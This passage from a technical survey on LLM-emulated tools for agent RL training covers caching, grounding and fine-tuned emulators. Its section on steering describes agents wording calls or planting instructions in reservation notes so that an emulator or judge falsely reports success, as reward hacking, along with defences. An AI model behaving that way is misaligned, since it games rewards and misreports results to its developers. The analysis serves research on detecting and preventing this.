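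$$J(p) = (1-p)\,J_{\text{normal}} + p\,J_{\text{failure}}.$$

Suppose one agent succeeds in 90% of attempts when every tool call works and 30% when one fails, while a more careful agent succeeds in 88% and 80%. If a tool call fails in 20% of attempts, the careful agent has the higher overall success rate, 86% to 78%. If one fails in only 1% of attempts, the careful agent's rate is slightly lower, 88% to 89%. The two rates are equal when a tool call fails in about 4% of attempts, so a developer who guesses how often failures occur could easily pick the wrong agent.

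## Can an agent steer its emulator?

An agent steers its emulator when it words a tool call so that the emulator returns a response the real tool would not give. A real booking function checks whether a payment ID matches an entry in the customer's profile, and unless the program has a security flaw, nothing else about the text affects the result. An emulator receives the ID in its prompt, alongside its instructions and the history, so whatever the agent writes as the ID can influence the response, either as evidence about the customer's account or as an instruction.

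Emulators often receive more of the agent's text than the arguments of one call. *PhGPO* (2026), a method for training agents to plan long sequences of tool calls, gives its emulator the task, the user's request, the tool's description, the arguments and the recent calls. It deletes completion markers from the recent calls, which should prevent an earlier claim that the task is finished from influencing the next response. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* describes TRUSTEE, a system whose emulator receives the whole trajectory and the user's goal. From the goal, the emulator can also infer which response would complete the task.

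### Why a call is poor evidence

Suppose the emulator has the same information about a fictional account as the agent. The agent's choice of call can then depend on the history and on chance, but not on hidden facts about the account. In the earlier notation,

$$\Pr(S_t = s \mid h_t, a_t) = \Pr(S_t = s \mid h_t) = b_t(s).$$

The call should therefore not change the emulator's estimate of the state. If `card_88` appears nowhere in the history, the agent's submitting it does not make it more likely to exist.

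Language models learn from ordinary text that people who enter a card number usually have the card. Suppose 95% of the payment IDs in a service's logs are valid. An emulator that had learned this rate would accept about 95% of well-formed IDs, and it would do well on a test drawn from the same logs. But an agent that guessed a well-formed ID would also succeed about 95% of the time in the emulator, and almost never with the real tool. An emulator can therefore be highly accurate on calls from careful agents and still reward guessing.

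The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a broader version of this problem as "hallucination drift". When an agent explores situations that were absent from the simulator's training, the simulator's responses diverge from those of any real environment.

The equation fails if the agent has information the emulator doesn't. A customer might have given the agent the card's ID in a message the emulator never received. The call is then evidence that the card exists, and an emulator that ignored it would reject a valid payment. Giving the emulator the full conversation solves that problem but also gives the agent more text to steer it with.

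### Three ways to steer

The argument of a tool call can presuppose a result. For example, an agent might search for the date of a merger that never took place. A real search engine may return irrelevant pages, but an emulator can make up a page that gives a date. This can happen when the emulator's prompt doesn't specify whether the merger took place. The false response then belongs to the set $R$ of responses that the prompt allows, and the query's wording only makes it more likely.

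*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns of a similar problem with simulated users. If they agree with an agent's errors, the agent can learn to win their approval without doing the task. The paper makes this point while discussing earlier work and doesn't test it.

An agent can also place instructions in a free-text field, such as a note on a reservation or the body of an email. A real booking service only stores the note, but an emulator may follow what it says about how the call should turn out. Security researchers call this prompt injection, though they usually worry about the reverse case, in which a web page or email contains instructions for the agent. Giving the emulator more data doesn't rule this out, because an instruction can lead it to contradict its metadata and confirm a seat on a full flight. The note also stays in the history, where it can affect responses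 to later calls.

Finally, the agent's text can sway the model that sets the reward. In Simia, one model both emulates the environment and assigns the reward, and Li and colleagues include the interaction history in its prompt. An agent could earn reward by describing a failed task as complete, or by getting the emulator to return a false confirmation that the judge later takes as evidence. Using one model for both jobs probably makes this easier, because the judge is likely to find the emulator's made-up responses plausible.

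TRUSTEE also uses one model for both jobs, but its judge receives a list of the tools the task should require, which the agent never sees. The list is useful independent information, but a call that steers the emulator would still pass if it used an expected tool.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes such behaviour as reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the developer wanted. The survey distinguishes manipulating the evaluator from manipulating the environment, for example by rewriting tests or tampering with logs. It presents environment manipulation as the later stage of an escalation that comes with more capable models. An emulator may make such manipulation much easier, because the agent can change the environment's behaviour with words and needs no access to files or logs.

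### How training could select for steering

Suppose the Denver flight is full, the emulator's metadata lists no free seats, and the judge rewards only a completed booking. The emulator correctly returns "no seats available" in seven of the agent's eight attempts. In the eighth, the agent happens to word its request as if the seat were already secured, and the emulator confirms the booking.

The steered attempt gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so under GRPO the steered attempt has an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others has about −0.38. Training then makes every token of the steered attempt more likely, including the misleading phrase, and makes the honest attempts less likely.

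*LOGIGEN* (2026), a system that generates training tasks with executable tools, criticises GRPO for giving every step of an attempt the same credit, even though a successful attempt can contain mistakes. The problem is worse in the Denver example because the mistake caused the success.

The agent only has to produce the wording occasionally. It doesn't need to intend to steer the emulator or represent it as a language model. If the phrase appears by chance in 1% of attempts, about 7.7% of groups of eight attempts will contain it at least once. A single update changes little, but repeated success on similar tasks could lead the agent to use the phrase regularly.

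More generally, if $k$ of $G$ attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of

$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}.$$

With eight attempts, this is 2.65 if one succeeds, 1 if four succeed and 0 if all eight succeed. The pressure is strongest while the trick is rare. Once every attempt uses it, the group provides no signal to correct it.

How much an agent gains by steering also depends on how often honest attempts succeed. If they always succeed, steering gains it nothing. The risk is greatest for tasks that are impossible in the emulator. An emulator that rejects too many valid calls makes more tasks impossible, and the only attempts that succeed may then be those with unusual wording.

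### A precedent from a video game

The best-known case of an agent exploiting a learned simulator predates this use of language models. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a simple game. The agent practised in a simulator, a neural network trained on recordings to predict the game. It discovered movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, but these movements didn't work in the real game.

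The researchers could adjust the randomness of the network's predictions with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the simulator but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than an agent acting at random (210). At 1.15, it survived for 918 steps in the simulator and 1,092 in the game. The added randomness made the simulator harder and its flaws more difficult to exploit reliably. Too much randomness also hurt performance in the real game, where survival fell to 753 steps at 1.30.

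Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking agents but unsafe for training them if they can exploit it. In the game experiment, the agent found such flaws through training, without being told to look for them. But that agent could only move left or right, so the experiment can't show how easily an agent could steer an emulator with text.

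### A simulated customer

*LOGIGEN* contains a similar experiment, but its language model plays the customer, and the tools are real programs on a database. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter agent twice, once with the customer, DeepSeek-V3.2, at a temperature of 0.1 and once at 1.0. They tested both agents on τ²-bench, a revised version of τ-bench, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the customer.

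The agent trained with the more predictable customer earned higher rewards and earned them sooner. Its score on retail tasks stayed high with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, but with GPT-4.1 it peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The other agent earned lower rewards during training, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the first agent's.

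*LOGIGEN* calls this "user-simulator hacking" and suggests that the agent learned phrases that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. The scores are consistent with that explanation, but also with ordinary overfitting. An agent used to how one customer gives information may misunderstand another, even if it manipulated neither. *LOGIGEN* infers the hacking from the curves alone. Transcripts of the agent's questions before and after the decline would help distinguish the two explanations.

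The agent may have had too much help from the customer, but it couldn't fake a booking, because the tools ran as code and its training reward depended on real changes to the database. An agent trained with a tool emulator and a model judge has neither restriction.

### Can a policy predict its simulator's verdict?

To test a related question, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained models to write plans for 72 simulated institutions, such as an airline with fare rules or a patent system. A simulator based on Gemini 3 Flash reads each plan, matches it to a list of possible actions, works out the consequences and computes a score. The agent's free text goes straight into the simulator's prompt, as it does with a tool emulator.

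On the 32 institutions based on real regulations, the trained models rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that regulators later closed. The models could have scored highly by exploiting the rules, which is what the researchers wanted to study, or by writing plans that appeal to Gemini. To check, the researchers paired plans from the same prompt and training iteration, one that had scored points and one that had not. They showed the policy model both plans and asked which the scoring system would rate higher.

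Across 441 pairs, each shown in both orders, the model was right 53.7% of the time. It was right 66.0% of the time when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when it came second, so it tended to pick the plan shown first. Averaging over both orders cancels this bias and leaves a slight ability to predict the verdict. If all 882 answers were independent, chance alone would produce a score at least this far from 50% in either direction about 3% of the time, but many pairs concern the same institution, so even this small effect is uncertain.

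The result is reassuring because a policy that had a clear idea of Gemini's preferences should have done much better. But there are several reasons why it is only indirect evidence about steering:

- Training can reinforce a phrase without giving the model any ability to recognise why it works. The test measures prediction, and selection doesn't require it.
- Both plans in a pair come from the same stage of training. If every plan had already adopted a persuasive phrase, the comparison couldn't reveal it.
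- Each institution had only 60 rollouts in the main experiment, which leaves little time for a rare phrase to spread.
- The policy wrote one plan and received one score. It made no tool calls, and it couldn't see a response and adjust its wording.

Liu and colleagues ran another check that bears more directly on whether the text misled the simulator. Human annotators compared 64 plans with the actions Gemini had recorded for them. The annotators accepted the recorded actions as a reasonable reading in 115 of 128 judgements (90%), and in 86% of judgements on plans where Gemini had recorded at least one action. Large-scale steering at this step should have produced more rejections. The annotators didn't check the later steps, in which the simulator works out consequences and awards points.

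One plan that the paper prints in full also restates the scoring rules and concludes that the traveller "achieves a high-reward score", text that a judge ought to ignore. This may be harmless repetition, because the prompt contained the scoring rules and asked for a high score. Deleting such sentences and scoring the plans again would show whether they affected the scores.

### What remains an inference

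Researchers have observed one agent exploiting a learned game simulator and another doing worse when a different model played the customer. They have also observed emulators inventing data to fit a tool call, as with nina_cho_7712. These results and the way GRPO works suggest, but do not directly show, that training teaches agents to word tool calls so that an emulator falsely reports success.

To demonstrate steering directly, an experiment would need to identify a wording that succeeds in the emulator but fails on the real tool, and show that the agent uses it more often after training than before. *LOGIGEN* had real tools, and Liu and colleagues' policy made no tool calls, so neither experiment could show this. The agent that Li and colleagues trained in an emulated office improved on the real software, which is some evidence that steering doesn't dominate, though a modest amount could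 still have gone unnoticed in those scores.

### Which defences block which route?

The ratings in this table follow from how each defence works, not from experiments that compare them.

| Defence | Presupposed results | Instructions in free text | Text that sways the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation by code | Blocks them where the facts are on record | Blocks them only if code decides the outcome | No effect |
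| Marking arguments as data | Little effect | Makes them less likely to work | Helps if the judge's prompt has the same marking |
| Separate judge | No effect | No effect | Helps, but the judge still reads the transcript |
| Varied emulators | Little effect if the models share the weakness | Makes them less reliable | Helps only if the judges vary too |
| Replay on real tools | Detects false successes | Detects false successes | Detects false successes |

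A program can check a payment ID against a stored list before the emulator receives the call, so an agent can't get an unlisted ID accepted by changing its wording. *LOGIGEN* goes further and turns its business rules into database triggers, small programs that run whenever a record changes. If a booking breaks a rule, the trigger rejects it and the agent gets a structured error.

Checking types and IDs doesn't stop instructions in a note, since a note can contain any text. To stop them, the program also has to determine the outcome and leave only the phrasing to the emulator. If the program finds no free seats, it can reject any response that confirms a booking. This defence requires stored facts, so it does little for a web search emulator. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a looser restriction for graphical interfaces, where some simulators can output only web code that a browser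 can render. It reports more stable rollouts than with open-ended simulation, but that doesn't show that these simulators resist steering.

The developer can mark the agent's arguments as data by putting them between delimiters and instructing the emulator to treat everything inside as literal values. This lowers the risk that the arguments will steer the emulator, but doesn't remove it, because the emulator still processes the text. Delimiters also don't correct false assumptions in the arguments.

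Hiding the agent's text from the emulator is more reliable when the outcome doesn't depend on what the text says. A program could replace a reservation note with a placeholder before the emulator sees the call, and restore the note wherever the placeholder appears in the response. It would also have to replace the note in the history, or the emulator would read it at the next call. This doesn't work for search queries and messages, because their content determines the response.

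A judge that is a different model from the emulator is less likely to share the emulator's blind spots, but it may still treat a false confirmation in the transcript as true. It also helps to remove the agent's comments about its own success and show the judge only the calls, the responses and any stored state. *LOGIGEN* avoids the problem by computing the reward from the database, without using the agent's descriptions of its work.

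Varying the emulators works best against steering when the tasks are solvable. Suppose a misleading phrase works on one of four emulators, and each attempt gets one of the four at random. An attempt that relies on the phrase then succeeds 25% of the time. If honest attempts succeed 50% of the time, training will discourage the phrase. If honest attempts always fail, training will still favour the phrase, though more slowly than if it worked on all four emulators.

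Raising the temperature is the simplest way to add variation, and both the video game and *LOGIGEN* provide some support for it. Using several different models, which *LOGIGEN* suggests as future work, should help more, since a higher temperature doesn't remove a model's consistent weaknesses. But assigning emulators at random makes comparisons within each group depend partly on luck, so the agent needs more attempts to learn the same amount.

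Restrictions on the agent's training look less promising. Liu and colleagues tried several in three of their simulated institutions, including a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without restrictions, the agent rediscovered 70% of the known loopholes. The strongest restriction, a lower sampling temperature for the agent, reduced this to 57% by making the agent explore less. These were loopholes in rules, so the figures may not apply to steering an emulator.

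**Replaying successes on real tools.** Replay is the only one of the five defences that checks the result itself. The developer takes a sample of rewarded rollouts, runs their calls on the real tool or a sandbox copy, and looks for rollouts that no longer succeed. If 5% of rewarded rollouts depend on steering, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one.

The real tool has to start from the state the emulator assumed. Otherwise a customer or flight that the emulator invented will make the replay fail even if the agent did nothing wrong. The recorded calls may also stop making sense after the first real response that differs from the emulated one, in which case the agent has to continue on its own. For services that are too risky or expensive to train on, even 60 replays may be impractical.

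A developer without a usable real tool can replay the call on the emulator with the free text removed or reworded neutrally and the other arguments unchanged. The emulator's output varies, so each version needs several runs. If the original wording usually gets a booking and the neutral version usually gets an error, the wording changed the result, at least where the real tool would ignore that text.

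## How much do caches and recorded responses help?

A response cache stores each call with its response and returns that response when the call recurs. This keeps an emulator from answering the same call differently. If the stored responses come from the real tool, reusing them also makes the environment more accurate. Such reuse is one form of grounding, which means tying emulated responses to recorded real responses, supplied data or the tool's code.

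### Four identical bookings

Suppose an agent attempts the Denver booking four times and makes exactly the same calls each time. When it checks for a seat, the emulator returns "1 seat left" in two attempts and "sold out" in the other two. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so GRPO assigns these advantages:

| Attempt | Emulator's response | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with one shared response |
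|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 seat left | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 seat left | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | Sold out | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | Sold out | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With one shared response, all four advantages are zero, which is correct because the agent did the same thing four times. The problem, as *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* describes it, is that the same call in the same situation can produce updates with opposite signs.

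If the actions are identical, the two positive and two negative updates cancel out. They may not cancel if the attempts differ in some irrelevant way. Suppose two of the four attempts look up the baggage rules first, and the emulator randomly returns "1 seat left" or "sold out" each time. In 10 of the 16 equally likely outcomes, the attempts with the lookup succeed more often or less often than those without it, so GRPO reinforces or discourages the lookup because of chance. These errors average out over many groups, but they slow learning.

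Responses only have to be the same for attempts that the algorithm compares with each other. They can differ between tasks, since real flights also sell out.

### StableToolBench's lookup rule

Guo and colleagues built their cache to keep a benchmark stable, but the same rule would work in training. For each call, the program follows these steps:

1. It looks up the tool's category, the tool, the API name and the arguments in the cache, and returns the stored response if there is one.
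2. If there is none, it calls the real API.
3. If the real API is unavailable, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response from the documentation and up to five real calls to the same API.
4. It saves the new response, whether real or emulated.

In February 2024 the cache held 164,980 responses, after a filter had removed about half of the original collection.

To test stability, the researchers disabled some of the working tools. The agents' pass rates fell considerably when a disabled tool returned only a failure message, but hardly changed when the emulator served as a fallback. The table shows results for four of the eight agents tested. "Single path" means that the agent follows one line of reasoning from start to finish, while "tree search" means that it can go back and try another branch.

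| Agent (2024 results) | No tools disabled | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613), single path | 49.1% | 48.7% | 51.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4 (0613), single path | 55.4% | 55.5% | 58.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, single path | 60.8% | 62.8% | 64.2% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, tree search | 73.2% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.2% |

With half of the tools disabled, all eight agents stayed within two points of their original pass rates. Using a different version of GPT-4 Turbo as the emulator, or changing its temperature, shifted the pass rates by at most about four points.

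These results show that the emulator keeps a benchmark running, but they are weaker evidence that its responses are correct. A language model judged whether each final answer solved the task, so an answer with an invented temperature can pass. Guo and colleagues accept this because they want a reasonable temperature rather than the real one. The experiment also provides little evidence about the cache, because calls to disabled tools went straight to the emulator.

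The hit rate, the share of calls that the cache can serve, is more informative. It was about 97% for four agents whose earlier calls were in the cache, and between 76% and 91% for four newer agents. An earlier version of the cache, with 92% as many entries, served only about 35% of calls, and the original contents alone served about 12%. The last 8% of entries therefore produced most of the hits, probably because they came from runs on the same tasks.

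High hit rates depend on the agent repeating calls. Reinforcement learning leads to some repeated calls because the agent attempts each task several times, but the agent also makes new calls as it changes during training. In *Firefly*, 42.2% of the agent's calls during training exactly matched a recorded one.

### When two calls mean the same thing

An exact lookup treats two calls as different if one has `date="2026-05-14"` and the other has `date="14 May 2026"`. It also distinguishes `origin="BOS"` from `origin="Boston"`, and a call that includes `passengers=1` from one that omits it because one passenger is the default. Each variant misses the cache, so two attempts that make equivalent calls can still get different responses.

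Code can solve part of this problem by putting every call into a standard form before the lookup, with sorted arguments, filled-in defaults and one date format. This does little for web searches, because an agent can word the same search in many different ways.

SynthAgent, the system in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, relies on the emulator to match new calls to earlier ones. For each task, the program keeps a list of earlier calls and their responses and puts the whole list in the emulator's prompt. If the list contains a call with the same meaning, the emulator repeats the recorded response. Otherwise it writes a new one, and the program adds it to the list. Matching and writing take a single pass through the model.

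The list stays short because each task has its own small set of tools, 4.1 on average. Sixteen attempts with ten calls each could produce at most 160 entries, but the list averaged 30.1 entries after training. By then, attempts averaged 13.4 interactions, some of which were questions to a simulated user. If half were tool calls, sixteen attempts would have made about 107 calls, and more than 70% of those would have reused a stored response.

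Having the list in the prompt also helps the emulator keep its responses to new calls consistent with recorded ones. An exact cache alone can cause contradictions. Suppose the agent requests the details of flight XA212 in one attempt, and the cache stores a fare of $189. In another attempt, the agent first runs a search that isn't in the cache, and the emulator, which sees only that attempt, invents a fare of $210 for the same flight. When the agent then requests the flight's details, the cache returns $189, which contradicts the search results. An emulator with the full list in its prompt could have used $189 in both places.

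Either method can fail when identical calls arrive at the same time. If all sixteen attempts make the same first call at the same moment, the store has no response to it yet, and the emulator may write sixteen different ones. To prevent this, the program has to hold back fifteen of the calls until the first response is ready.

*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* says the list significantly improves training stability, but doesn't report training without it. Its ablations (experiments that remove or change one part of a system) cover the training data, the vagueness of the agent's instructions, the number of teacher demonstrations and the size of the emulator. The seat example makes some improvement likely, but nobody has measured its size.

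### ParaAgent's three components

*ParaAgent* trains its agent in an environment that combines ordinary code, a language model and a cache. The code checks that the tool exists and that the arguments fit the schema, and sometimes injects an error. If a valid call matches an entry in the cache, the agent gets the stored response. If there is no match, a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model writes a response, and the program adds it to the cache.

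The developers trained this model on 241,949 request-response pairs, selected from 747,226. They describe the pairs as real-world data, and most come from public APIs, tool servers and web searches. But a language model wrote the tool responses in 10,000 of the pairs, which come from the dataset of Li and colleagues. Language models also helped to clean and complete the data.

The pairs cover at most about 12,000 tools, while the environment offers 50,011. The model has therefore never been trained on responses from at least three quarters of the tools, and for those it has to rely on the documentation and what it learned from other tools.

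The model's prompt contains only the tool's documentation and the current request. This makes caching simple, because the response can't depend on earlier calls. It also prevents both the model and the cache from accounting for an earlier booking or cancellation. This matters little for the information lookups that make up much of the training data, but it matters a lot for a booking service.

The injected errors can bring back the inconsistency that a cache removes. The developers used an error rate of 5% when generating demonstrations. If they used the same rate in reinforcement learning and drew errors separately for each attempt, eight attempts that each made the same call once would get mixed results about a third of the time. *ParaAgent* tests the effects of its training stages and rewards, but not of the cache.

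### Reading after a write

A cache that identifies calls only by tool and arguments returns outdated responses once the agent changes the data behind them. In the cancellation example from the discussion of state drift, the agent lists a customer's reservations, cancels the Seattle flight and lists the reservations again. Both listing calls use the same tool and arguments, so the cache returns the first list again, with the cancelled flight still on it.

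| Call | Key with tool and arguments only | Key that also includes earlier changes |
|---|---|---|
| `list_reservations("u_4471")` | Not in the cache. The emulator returns R10418 and R10391 | The same |
| `cancel_reservation("R10391")` | Not in the cache. The emulator confirms | The same |
| `list_reservations("u_4471")` | In the cache: R10418 and R10391, which is wrong | Not in the cache. The emulator writes a new list, which should contain only R10418 |

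A good emulator might have accounted for the cancellation, but with the simpler key the program returns the cached response without calling the emulator. A mistake the emulator might make only occasionally therefore happens every time.

Adding a version number that goes up after every change fixes the problem within this attempt, but not when several attempts share a cache. If the agent cancels the Denver flight in a second attempt, both attempts are at version 1, but their customers have different reservations. The second attempt could then get the first attempt's reservation list, which omits the Seattle flight and still includes the Denver flight, although the second attempt cancelled only the Denver flight. SynthAgent's list has the same weakness because its entries contain only the tool, the arguments and the response. Its emulator would need other information to detect that a stored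 response no longer applies.

The key therefore has to identify which changes have happened. Let $w_t$ be the sequence of state-changing calls before call $t$. The cache should store the response under

$$k_t = (a_t, w_t).$$

If every attempt starts from the same state and the tool is deterministic, $w_t$ determines the current state, so $k_t$ determines the response. An environment that keeps its state in a database can instead use a fingerprint of the database's contents. Cancelling two flights in either order would then produce the same key, if the order does not affect the data.

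The cache needs this key for writes as much as for reads. If an agent submits the same booking twice, a cache with the simpler key returns the first confirmation again, so the agent never learns that a real airline might have sold it a second seat.

*TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to tools that actually run. In its example, an agent reads a file, edits it and reads it again. The program stores every sequence of calls as a path through a tree, and reuses a response only if the whole sequence matches. If only the beginning matches, it can restore a saved copy of the environment from that point and run the remaining calls. Developers can mark tools that never change anything, and the program ignores calls to those tools when it compares sequences.

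The stricter key reduces cache hits. In terminal tasks, where any command might change a file, between 14% and 25% of calls were in the cache on average. The average was 33% for database queries, which only read data but vary in wording, and 64% for video analysis, where only two of the tools change anything. Rewards during training were about the same with and without the cache, as one would expect from exact reuse of real responses, so the benefit in these experiments was speed.

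On the database task, a cache hit took 6.5 milliseconds and a normal call took 56.6, which is 8.7 times as long. Two thirds of the calls still take the full time, so the average falls only to about 40 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.4. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues report an expected speedup of 2.9 because they multiply 8.7 by the hit rate, which ignores the misses. Similarly, a cache that serves a third of an emulator's calls can remove at most a third of the cost of generating responses.

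The developer also has to label tools correctly. A fare search looks read-only, but some airlines might hold the quoted price for a few minutes. If the label is wrong, the cache will return old values without any sign of a problem.

### When the stored response is wrong

A human evaluator checked 50 responses from Guo and colleagues' emulator and found three of them unreasonable. If such a response is cached, every later attempt gets the same mistake, whereas without a cache the next attempt will probably get a better response.

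Suppose the emulator wrongly returns "payment not found" for a valid card, and the cache repeats this error in all eight attempts at a task. The agent then either fails every time and learns nothing, or works around the error, such as by charging a different card, and learns to prefer that workaround. Unlike an occasional wrong refusal, this mistake doesn't average out over more attempts.

False successes can persist in the same way. If an agent's misleading note leads the emulator to confirm a seat on a full flight, the cache stores that confirmation under the note's exact wording. That wording then works every time, even if it worked only occasionally before.

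Some of the mistakes in a cache come from how developers fill it. Guo and colleagues instruct their emulator to leave the error field empty in every response and return practical content, which pushes it towards reporting success even when the real tool would report an error. Their filter for recorded responses also discards any that contain phrases such as "not found" or "not available". This removes responses from services that no longer work, but it would also remove a correct response such as "payment not found".

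A cache makes mistakes easier to correct. With about 30 stored responses per task, a developer can check the most frequently used ones and replace a bad one for all later attempts. Recording whether each response came from the real tool or the emulator makes it easier to replace emulated responses with real ones when they become available.

### Reuse, examples or data?

Recorded responses can ground an emulator even when none was recorded for the agent's exact call. In the earlier booking example, the fare was $189 and a $12 fee appeared only in the tool's code, so the correct total was $201.

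| Grounding | What it contributes to this booking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reuse | The right total, if someone recorded this very booking in the same state | Covers only calls that someone has already made |
| Retrieved examples | A recorded booking with a fare of $150 and a total of $162, which suggests a $12 fee | The emulator may copy details that belong to the other booking |
| Supplied data | The fare, the customer's cards and the number of free seats | Omits rules that appear only in the code |

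Examples mainly show how the tool behaves, while supplied data describes its current state. An emulator could work out the $201 with both, but not with either alone. The reference conversation in Li and colleagues' prompt can partly serve both purposes, because it contains records as well as examples of how the tools respond. *Gecko* instead supplies a short summary of what earlier calls have changed, which keeps its responses consistent but doesn't tie them to a real service. None of these projects compares the methods on the same tools, so this ranking by strengths and weaknesses is inferred from how the methods work.

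*Firefly* combines reuse and examples. A program returns the recorded response if the agent's call is identical to a recorded one. Otherwise, it retrieves the most similar recorded calls, and a language model decides whether to reuse one of their responses, write a new response based on them or return an error. The results for 124,765 calls made during evaluation were:

| Outcome | Share of calls |
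|---|---|
| Recorded response to the identical call | 33.1% |
| Recorded response chosen by the model | 18.4% |
| New response written by the model | 13.8% |
| Error | 34.7% |

Excluding errors, 78.9% of the responses were exact copies of real ones. But a copied response can still be wrong for the call, for example, if the model reuses the results for 14 May when the agent asked for 15 May. Only about half of the non-error responses were recorded for the exact call the agent made.

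The errors are a bigger concern. The model returns an error when a call differs in meaning from every recorded call it has retrieved, and some of these rejected calls would have worked on the real tool. *Firefly* argues that this rarely affects valid calls, because 66.8% of the calls in failed attempts differed substantially from the recorded ones, compared with 13.8% in successful attempts. But an agent that makes a valid new call and gets an error is likely to fail, and that call then counts toward the 66.8%. The comparison therefore can't separate invalid calls from valid ones that the environment didn't support. Running a sample of the rejected calls on the real tools would show how many were valid.

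Recordings can also conflict. A weather tool returns different temperatures on different days, but each task has one correct answer, based on one recorded response. *Firefly* therefore prioritizes recordings from the task's own reference solution.

It avoids the problem of reading after a write by excluding tools that keep state between calls. It also excludes tools that require a login, so a booking service would fail both criteria. These and two other criteria left 240 of about 3,000 tool servers. Recorded responses are therefore easiest to collect for search and lookup tools, which are also the safest for an agent to practise on directly. For tools that change things, a developer needs a test account from the provider or has to rely on supplied data.

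## Is a model trained to emulate tools better than a prompted general model?

Training makes a small model much better at emulating tools, sometimes better than a general model many times its size. The advantage is clearest for tools whose real responses were in the training data. It shrinks for unfamiliar tools, and one large model didn't improve on tool calls.

### What the training data can teach

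Most developers begin with supervised fine-tuning, here on prompts $x$ and the tool responses $o$ that should follow them. Write $q$ for the source that produced the responses and $p_\theta$ for the emulator. For each prompt, training reduces the average of

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim q}\left[-\log p_\theta(o \mid x)\right] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the source's own randomness, which training can't change. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the emulator is from the source and is zero only when they match. A perfectly trained emulator therefore reproduces its source. If another language model wrote the responses, training can at best produce a cheaper copy of that model, including any mistakes the developers didn't filter out.

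In the Denver booking, the fare is $189, and the tool's code adds a $12 fee that the schema doesn't mention.

| Source of the data | What it can teach about this tool | What it can't teach |
|---|---|---|
| Real request-response pairs | Totals are $12 above the fare, and errors have a particular wording | Changes that no response reports |
| Pairs written by a language model | The right fields and types, and a total that fits the fare | The $12 fee |
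| Execution logs with stored state | The fee, and that a booking also lowers the number of free seats | Anything about tools that nobody can run |

An emulator can't learn from any of these sources whether a new customer has card_88 on file, so that information still has to come from the prompt or the history.

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, started with real request-response pairs. They collected documentation from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for APIs, and had a language model invent realistic situations for using each API, then write requests to fit them. This gave more varied requests than writing them straight from the documentation. The researchers sent 200 requests to each working API and recorded the responses. They discarded most failed calls but kept about 10,000 with missing or incorrect parameters, so that the emulator would learn to return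 errors. GPT-4o wrote extra pairs, modelled on ten real examples at a time. The final training set had 95,272 pairs for 7,437 APIs, or about 13 per API.

They also had GPT-4o remove real responses that didn't match the documentation, because poor documentation can confuse a model in training. But they train on real responses because documentation leaves out much of what a tool does. The filter probably also removes some of this undocumented behaviour, which an agent will still encounter when it uses the real tools.

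*GTM* used language models to generate data for its general emulator. A model listed fields such as finance and healthcare, divided them into subfields and wrote tool schemas for each. Schemas from two existing datasets brought the total to more than 20,000 tools. A model then wrote calls and responses, and the pipeline checked their format, looked for contradictory parameters and confirmed that each response suited its call. For longer exchanges, the pipeline grouped tools with similar descriptions and built conversations that ended in a call based on earlier turns. It created errors by altering valid calls to have a wrong type, a missing parameter, a nonexistent parameter or an unsuitable value. These errors do not include service failures such as timeouts or expired logins.

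Liu and colleagues trained on execution logs, which contain the state before and after each call. *Qwen-AgentWorld* used more than ten million recorded trajectories from its developers' machines, public logs and earlier agent runs.

### Tools that were in the training data

MirrorAPI is a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on the RapidAPI pairs. Its prompt contains a tool's documentation and one request, with no history of earlier requests. The table compares it with Qwen2.5 7B before this fine-tuning and with o1-preview, a general reasoning model from 2024. The first number in each cell is a score out of 10 from GPT-4o, which judged whether the response followed the documentation and the request. The second is BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the response shares with the real one, on a scale of 0 to 100.

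| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | o1-preview | MirrorAPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful calls, APIs seen in training (300) | 2.8 / 8.9 | 5.2 / 14.2 | 8.7 / 80.2 |
| Successful calls, unseen APIs (200) | 3.0 / 7.5 | 7.7 / 19.2 | 6.9 / 35.6 |
| Failed calls, unseen APIs (100) | 1.7 / 9.2 | 1.8 / 8.4 | 8.3 / 89.9 |

On familiar APIs, MirrorAPI's responses were far closer to the real ones than any general model's. Similarity was highest (86.3) for the third of APIs with the fewest training pairs and lowest (74.2) for the third with the most, so more training data per API doesn't seem to explain MirrorAPI's advantage. Perhaps the APIs with few pairs return short or nearly fixed responses, which are easy to reproduce.

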